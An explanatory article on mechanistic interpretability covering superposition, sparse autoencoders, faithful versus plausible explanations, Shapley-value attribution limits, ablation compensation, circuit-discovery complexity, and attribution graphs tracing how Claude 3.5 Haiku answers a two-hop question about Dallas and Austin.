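# Explaining AI conclusions assembled from distributed information

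## How neural networks spread information and what an explanation must do

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs improve. When a trained network answers a question, many small calculations each contribute to the answer, but usually no single one contains it. This makes the answer hard to explain, and it is unclear what true account anyone could give of how the network reached it, or whether the network could give one itself.

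Some explanations come from researchers who look inside the network, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and lists incompleteness first among the field's limitations. A researcher may find a real computation, such as a layer that retrieves a fact about Paris, without knowing whether it is enough to produce the answer or is one of several that produce it together. Other explanations come from the model itself. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will usually give a sensible explanation. But the same network produces that explanation by the same kind of calculation as the answer, and nothing in the design forces the two to agree.

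### How a transformer computes an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

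The lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in those proportions. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position.

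Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to a running list of numbers at that position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the residual stream after three layers is

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the embedding and a and m are what the attention part and the MLP of each layer added. At the last position, one more table of weights turns the final sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

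The score for a word such as "Austin" is approximately the sum of contributions from each layer, and the size of each contribution can be calculated. This breakdown explains less than it seems to, because the contributions are not independent. What layer 3 adds, for example, depends on what layers 1 and 2 have already added to the residual stream.

### Where the information is

Information can be scattered in at least four places, and they call for different kinds of explanation.

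A neural network can spread information over the units of one activation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

A network can also spread information over layers and text positions. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one layer's output feeds into another's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found one route that goes through "Texas" and a parallel shortcut that skips it. Using several methods at once seems to be common. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models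 that draw on memorised answers, rules of thumb and proper algorithms at the same time.

The weights are a third place where information is spread. Hinton and his co-authors pointed out that each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular memory is stored. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the network's estimate of whether gorillas like onions shifts too. A language model learns in this way from a huge number of documents, and each document slightly changes many weights. The weights keep the combined effect, with no record of which document did what. Hinton and his co-authors also concluded that such a network has no sharp line between remembering something and plausibly reconstructing it,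 which matters for explanations.

The last place is the chain of thought, the text that the model writes before its answer. Each token is fed back in as input, so part of the work happens in text that people can read. The rest stays in the activations, which later positions can use directly through attention. Intermediate steps that are not written out are called latent reasoning.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

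*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example about coloured shapes to point out that the word "distributed" covers two quite different arrangements. In the first, which Olah calls composition, a network could have one unit for green and another for square, and represent a green square by switching on both. This is easy to interpret because each unit still means one thing. In the second, called superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. A direction or pattern that stands for one concept in this way is called a feature.

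The smallest useful case has three concepts and two units. An activation is then a point in the plane, and each concept gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network represents a set of concepts by adding their arrows. It reads how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activation by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results. This calculation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for an arrow with either of the other two.

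| Active concepts | Activation | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only concept 1 is present, the other two readings should be zero but are −0.5. This is interference, and the ReLU removes it completely. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same triangle in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and note that no method of reading can then distinguish all three concepts from none, because the two activations are identical.

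A network might accept such errors because they can be rare. If each of three concepts is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs contain exactly one concept and only about 0.03% contain two or more, so representing the third concept adds very little error. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, training gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. They thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from this to real networks.

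The triangle also shows the problem with explanations in terms of single units. The first unit reads 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for either of the others. "The first unit was at 0.5" is a true statement about the second row of the table, but nobody could tell from it that concepts 1 and 2 were present without knowing the arrows.

Nobody knows these directions in a real model, so researchers try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a large collection of the model's activations. It turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions that it learns. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and, in the standard design, the total size of the z's, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. Given enough activations from the triangle, it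 should ideally find the three arrows, but autoencoders often find other directions instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. All four accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. A sensible-looking label on a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

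### Faithful, plausible and complete

An explanation of a network's answer can be judged by three separate criteria. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, plausible if it convinces people, and complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the first two. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers often mistake an incomplete explanation for a false one, and that some omission is unavoidable when a line of text has to represent a computation spread over a whole network.

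Suppose a woman takes the long road home because of three things: the radio reported a jam on the bridge, she wanted bread from a bakery on the way, and she has an old habit of turning off when there is a lorry in front of her. When her husband asks why she is late, she could answer in several ways.

- "There was a lorry in front of me." This is faithful, since the lorry did play a part. It is not very convincing, and it leaves out most of the story.
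- "I wanted to look at the autumn leaves." He believes her at once, but the leaves never crossed her mind. The answer is plausible and nothing else.
- "The jam, the bread, the lorry, and my horoscope told me to." If she read no horoscope, this is complete without being faithful, because it adds a cause that did nothing. He doesn't believe it either.

"There was a jam on the bridge" is a faithful and plausible explanation, though incomplete, and most people would be satisfied with it. But the line between incomplete and unfaithful can be unclear. If she would have gone for the bread even without the jam, then mentioning only the jam is misleading, even though the jam was real.

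Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing false explanation may be worse than none. They also argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise the program's true process would not need the explanation. Usefulness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlighted words over the punctuation and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show how the program reached its answer.

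Full faithfulness is probably out of reach too. An explanation simplifies the model's real process, so it will depart from that process on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness rated on a scale, for a specific task or kind of input, instead of judged as a yes or no. For completeness, Zaman and Srivastava suggest a practical standard of enough detail for an outside observer to predict the model's answer. They add that an explanation can meet this standard and still omit something that influenced the model.

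A sentence can name several causes, as the driver's could, so *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) seems to overstate the limit in general when it claims that a single narrative captures at most one of the many causal pathways that run at the same time. But no readable text can list thousands of small contributions and how they interact. A summary may or may not pick the ones that mattered, so each summary needs to be tested.

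### Reading a state and changing it

Such tests rest on two basic kinds of evidence. A researcher can read a state by recording the activations and checking whether they predict some property, usually with a probe, a small model trained to make that prediction. A researcher can also intervene by changing an activation, a weight or a text and seeing what else changes. Ablation deletes a part, for instance by setting it to zero, while patching copies in a value from another run of the model. In the triangle, a researcher could save the activation from an input with concept 3, paste it into a run on an input with concept 1, and see whether the output switches.

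Reading information from a network's activations does not by itself show that they cause its output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activation at some layer and y the refusal. A successful probe shows that p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing h helps to predict y. But h may predict the refusal without causing it if an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both. To test whether h causes the refusal, we need p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when someone sets the activation to a new value h′ and lets the rest of the network run. Estimating this requires an intervention, or strong assumptions in place of one.

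A probe can find a concept for which the network has no feature. Olah describes a code with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although the code has no feature for red.

Experiments show that information a probe can read from a network may not affect the network's output, and that information a probe can barely read may affect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions that showed the objects, yet patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even where probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares equal-sized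 sets of features extracted by a sparse autoencoder. Ablating features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than ablating features that mattered only to the probe.

Interventions can also mislead. In the triangle, take an input with concept 2 only, so that the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and ablate the second unit. The activation becomes (−0.5, 0), and the readings for concepts 1, 2 and 3 are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Concept 2 has grown weaker, but concept 3 now appears even though it was not in the input. Anyone who measured only the output could conclude that the second unit normally suppresses concept 3. Even a clean result supports only a limited claim. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing an activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is the mechanism of refusal.

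A small effect is just as hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe work by Wes Gurnee and others on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The neuron in the larger model may matter little, or other neurons may take over its function. Ablating one neuron at a time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

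## Dividing credit among parts that act together

Deleting one part at a time can mislead even in a system small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a system has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both are 1. We want to know how much each input contributed to the output. Deleting an input means setting it back to a baseline value, here 0.

Suppose a system has two inputs, both equal to 1. If it computes AND, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so deleting either input lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each input then seems responsible for the whole output, and the separate effects sum to 2 although the output is only 1. If the system computes OR, deleting either input changes nothing because the other is enough. The separate effects sum to 0, although deleting both inputs would lower the output to 0.

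### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, and it also works for the parts of a system. Imagine the parts joining one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in the output at the moment it joins. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present, the value of part i out of n parts is

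φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, the value of input 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

For AND this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and for OR it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The values now sum to the output, which removes the double counting. But someone who sees only "½ and ½" cannot tell whether both inputs are needed or either one is enough.

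Credit is harder to divide for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1, adding either one raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second. Each input's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, even though changing either one flips the output.

One bracket in the formula is the effect of adding input 1 to an empty system, and the other is the effect of adding it to a system that already has input 2. The Shapley value averages these two effects, which hides the difference between AND and OR. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the interaction between the inputs, v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which distinguishes AND from OR.

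| Rule | Change when an input joins alone | Change when it joins the other | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Average of the inputs | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Three quite different systems have the same Shapley values but differ in how their parts interact. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and about a million subsets.

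### LIME and SHAP

Researchers apply the same idea to real models by giving each input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel, a number for its share in the answer. They call this feature attribution, where "feature" means an input and not a direction in the activations. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are post-hoc, which means they are applied to a finished model. Both run the model on altered inputs. LIME makes many slightly changed copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, replacing deleted inputs with values from a baseline such as the training data.

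LIME has the same problem. If it gave equal weight to all four inputs of the small systems, its coefficients would be ½ for AND, ½ for OR and 0 for XOR, the same as the Shapley values. In practice it gives more weight to copies close to the original, which moves the coefficients towards the one-at-a-time deletion effects.

People draw practical conclusions from such numbers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. XOR shows that this doesn't follow, and the paper's theorem shows that the problem is much more general.

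The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. (Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but it doesn't mean that the explanation leaves nothing out.) Second, if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must get the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes values some distance from the case in question, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

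Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, suppose income is the only input, the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so income's attribution is f(1) − f(0). If f(0) equals f(1), the attribution is 0, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around an income of 1.

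This result limits what the numbers can guarantee. It does not prove that they are usually misleading, and for a linear model they are correct. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on questions of this kind. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as LIME, could do better on tables of data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with that input changed.

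### Compensation after ablation

The same difficulty comes up inside a network, with layers and neurons in place of inputs. Researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues recommend studying circuits because describing features one by one misses the effects of their interaction. The standard way to find a circuit is to ablate components and keep the ones whose removal changes the output. This works when the output needs every component (AND) but fails when any one of them is enough (OR).

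*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed how often this might matter. The researchers studied a language model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured each layer's direct contribution, which is how much its own output added to the score of the model's top answer. They then measured how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it, but for most prompts and layers the fall was smaller.

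In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention in layer 20. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though here it was only partial. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout could not explain the compensation.

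Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on when a network appears to repair itself. A small calculation shows how that could be. Suppose component c adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always adds −½ times whatever c added. The score is 2 − 1 = 1. Deleting c makes both contributions 0, so the score falls by only 1, half of what c had directly contributed. The later component's change from −1 to 0 looks like compensation, but it followed the same rule throughout.

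They looked for such counterweights in four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. Then they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

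E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on λ. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as λ falls. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that stays idle until the main signal fails would have produced a bent line.

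Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that counterweights are one cause, but they studied one task at one text position and chose units by their effect on words about truth and falsity. They also found that ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, corresponds to different values of λ on different prompts, so the experimenter doesn't control how much signal it removes.

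A small ablation effect may therefore mean that the component is unimportant, that it has a backup, or that another component had been cancelling part of its contribution.

### Testing from both directions

A partial remedy is to run both of the experiments that the Shapley value averages. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They changed one name to make a corrupted version. They then used noising, which runs the model on the original sentence with activations patched in from the corrupted one, and denoising, which does the reverse.

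Noising finds all the connections into an AND, since losing any one of them is enough to break it. Denoising finds all the connections into an OR, since restoring any one of them is enough. Both find connections whose effects add up. Chen and colleagues could therefore sort connections by which experiment found them, and they checked the sorting by removing one or two connections at a time. Removing one connection from the OR group had little effect. Removing one from the AND group did about as much damage as removing two, while in the additive group removing two did much more damage than removing one.

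The sorting also fit the components' functions. OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND connections tended to come from components with different functions. The method depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, because otherwise it puts some additive connections in the wrong group. The new circuits did not reproduce the model's output any better by themselves, but deleting them damaged the model's performance more, so they had left out less of what mattered.

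### Several circuits for one behaviour

An explanation in terms of circuits consists of an algorithm and a place in the network where the algorithm runs. Neither has to be unique. Here is a network with four neurons that computes XOR of two inputs a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The network answers "yes" if the output is above ½. The output is 2 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so every answer is right. If h₃ and h₄ are deleted, the remaining pair still gets all four cases right, and anyone who studied it would conclude that the network checks for one input without the other. If h₁ and h₂ are deleted instead, the remaining pair also gets all four cases right, but the conclusion would be that the network counts the inputs and cancels the result if there are two. The two circuits share no neurons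 and use different algorithms.

Both accounts are incomplete because the network does both things at once, as further ablations can show. Deleting h₄ alone makes the network answer "yes" to (1, 1), which should not happen if h₁ and h₂ alone computed the answer. But deleting h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone changes no answer, so a researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would find only h₄ and would not find an algorithm.

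The circuits found in real models also vary with how researchers look for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers got substantially different circuits after swapping a concept's examples for equivalent ones or paraphrasing the prompts. Chen and colleagues saw variation even on a fixed task when they repeated each search 30 times with different random starting points. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, circuits found by noising alone differed from each other in about 90 more connections, on average, than circuits found by noising and denoising together. This fits their view that an incomplete search picks one branch of an OR more or less by chance.

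### How hard it is to find a circuit

Finding the smallest circuit that works might settle such questions, but the search is computationally intractable in general, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. The problem is to decide, given an MLP, one input and a size limit, whether some circuit within the limit gives the same output as the full network when every other neuron is deleted. This is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case without the running time exploding as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and on the usual assumptions of the field, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to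 the smallest size.

The same thing happens with explanations in terms of inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is, for different models, to find the smallest set of input values that is enough to determine the model's answer. This is easy for a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, and hard for networks with more layers. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that one hidden layer is enough to make it hard.

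These are worst-case results, so trained networks may still have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They mainly suggest searching for a less demanding target, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. Some of its other neurons may do nothing.

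Such a circuit is easy to find. A researcher can start with the whole network, delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. In the XOR network with input (1, 0), deleting in the order h₁, h₂, h₃ changes the answer at the third step and leaves h₃ and h₄ as the circuit, even though h₄ is 0 on this input. Deleting in the opposite order, starting from h₄, leaves only h₁. Both are circuits of this weaker kind, and the order of deletion determines which one the researcher finds. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, gives interesting results because it is good at finding such circuits.

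Researchers can still test a small group of components exhaustively. Ten suspected components can be deleted in 1,023 possible combinations, and trying them all would show whether any of the ten back each other up. Others are working on searches with guarantees. *Certified Circuits* proposes guarantees of stability, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

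### Parameter decomposition

Some of the difficulty may come from dividing the network into the wrong parts. Neurons, attention heads and layers are units of the design, and there is no reason to expect each to hold a single computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that tries to find better parts in the weights. Four of the eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

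The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each table of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points in the direction v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A second network estimates, for every token, how important each piece is to the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights and the number of important pieces to be small. It also requires the output to stay roughly the same when the unimportant pieces are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training tries some at random and searches for the ones that change the output most.

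The requirement about combinations addresses the OR problem. If two pieces back each other up, deleting either one alone has no effect, so both would look unimportant in single ablations. Under this requirement, at least one must count as important, because otherwise some allowed combination would delete both and change the output. Two pieces that cancel each other out must both count as important, since deleting just one would change the output. For a pair of backups, however, the requirement does not determine which one should get the credit.

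Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered for a given token. When they repeated the decomposition with room for half, the same, twice and four times as many pieces, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed at roughly 6,500–7,000. Transcoders, a related method based on activations, by contrast kept finding more features as the available room grew, which suggests that they were splitting concepts more and more finely.

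The pieces often span several of the model's built-in parts. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, which work in parallel and which researchers usually study one by one. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every piece they checked in two of the four tables of weights was spread across more than one head. One pair of pieces used several heads at once to make the model attend to the previous token. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time could easily have missed this. As a further check, the researchers edited by hand the pieces involved in predicting emoticons, and those predictions changed as intended.

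The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. With all the pieces switched on, the prediction error was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces marked as important, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original model's error after 8–12% of its training. A long enough search also found damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original on a scale where 0 means no change and deleting every table of weights gives about 67. The change was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. They argue that a faithful decomposition would not need to withstand every such attack, but a change of 25 means that some pieces marked as unimportant clearly matter in combination.

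## Joining two facts without writing a step

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", most people would think of Texas and then of its capital, Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. Texas is the bridge entity, the thing both facts have in common. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" shows the bridge entity in its output. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes only "Austin", which would be the same answer whether it went through Texas or had learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

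### How to build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find evidence of both routes. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The method begins by replacing the model's neurons with features that people can interpret. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes what goes into the MLPs and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer 3, with x₃ as the residual stream, the calculation is

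a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

E₃ holds the weights that layer 3 features use to read their input. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which gives a₃, the list of how active each feature is. D₁₃ holds the weights that layer 1 features use to write to layer 3, and so on. Training brings the prediction ŷ₃ as close as possible to the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

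Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns (the weights between positions) and the numbers used for rescaling from the original model's run and hold them fixed. These corrections force the copy's output to match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the copy works in the same way.

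With these quantities fixed, features affect each other in a simple way. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the total weight of the paths that lead directly from s to t. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node 0.3, the total input is 3.8, and the graph shows where each part came from.

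Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program scores each node by its influence on the answer along all paths and removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of the behaviour explained. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it and group similar features by hand. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part matters for this prompt.

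The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the same features in the original model. They settled on the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects.

### The Texas step and the shortcut

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then feed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

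To check this, the researchers suppressed one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

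In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the text still said Dallas. If it had used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have changed the answer.

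We can't tell from the swap how much each route contributes to the normal answer, because the swap both removes Texas and pushes towards another state, and a hard enough push might override a strong shortcut. Replacements that were not US states did need a harder push. The graph also contains a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is likely, much like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure.

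There is less evidence for the shortcut than for the Texas step, because the transcoder can create shortcuts of its own. Ameisen and colleagues tested the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at layer 1, which made the graph easier to read but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. In toy networks with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder can even turn a two-step computation into a sum of one-step ones, because doing so can lower the penalty on active features. A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" may therefore be a real association in the model, or partly a product of the method.

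### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

Some of the rest is in the error nodes. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so roughly a fifth of what the MLPs produced has no explanation. The share can be much higher on unusual text. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues also tested an uncorrected replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard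 because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

The graphs leave attention almost entirely unexplained. The method copies the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention picks out the word that came after "Aunt" the last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but not to anything that connected 1945 with the war. This is less of a problem for the Dallas question because the crucial step is looking up facts, which the MLPs seem to do.

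The effects of interventions also match the graph less well the more layers they pass through. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The case studies used coarser tests, which usually changed whole groups of features, and the researchers chose the layer where the change had the largest effect.

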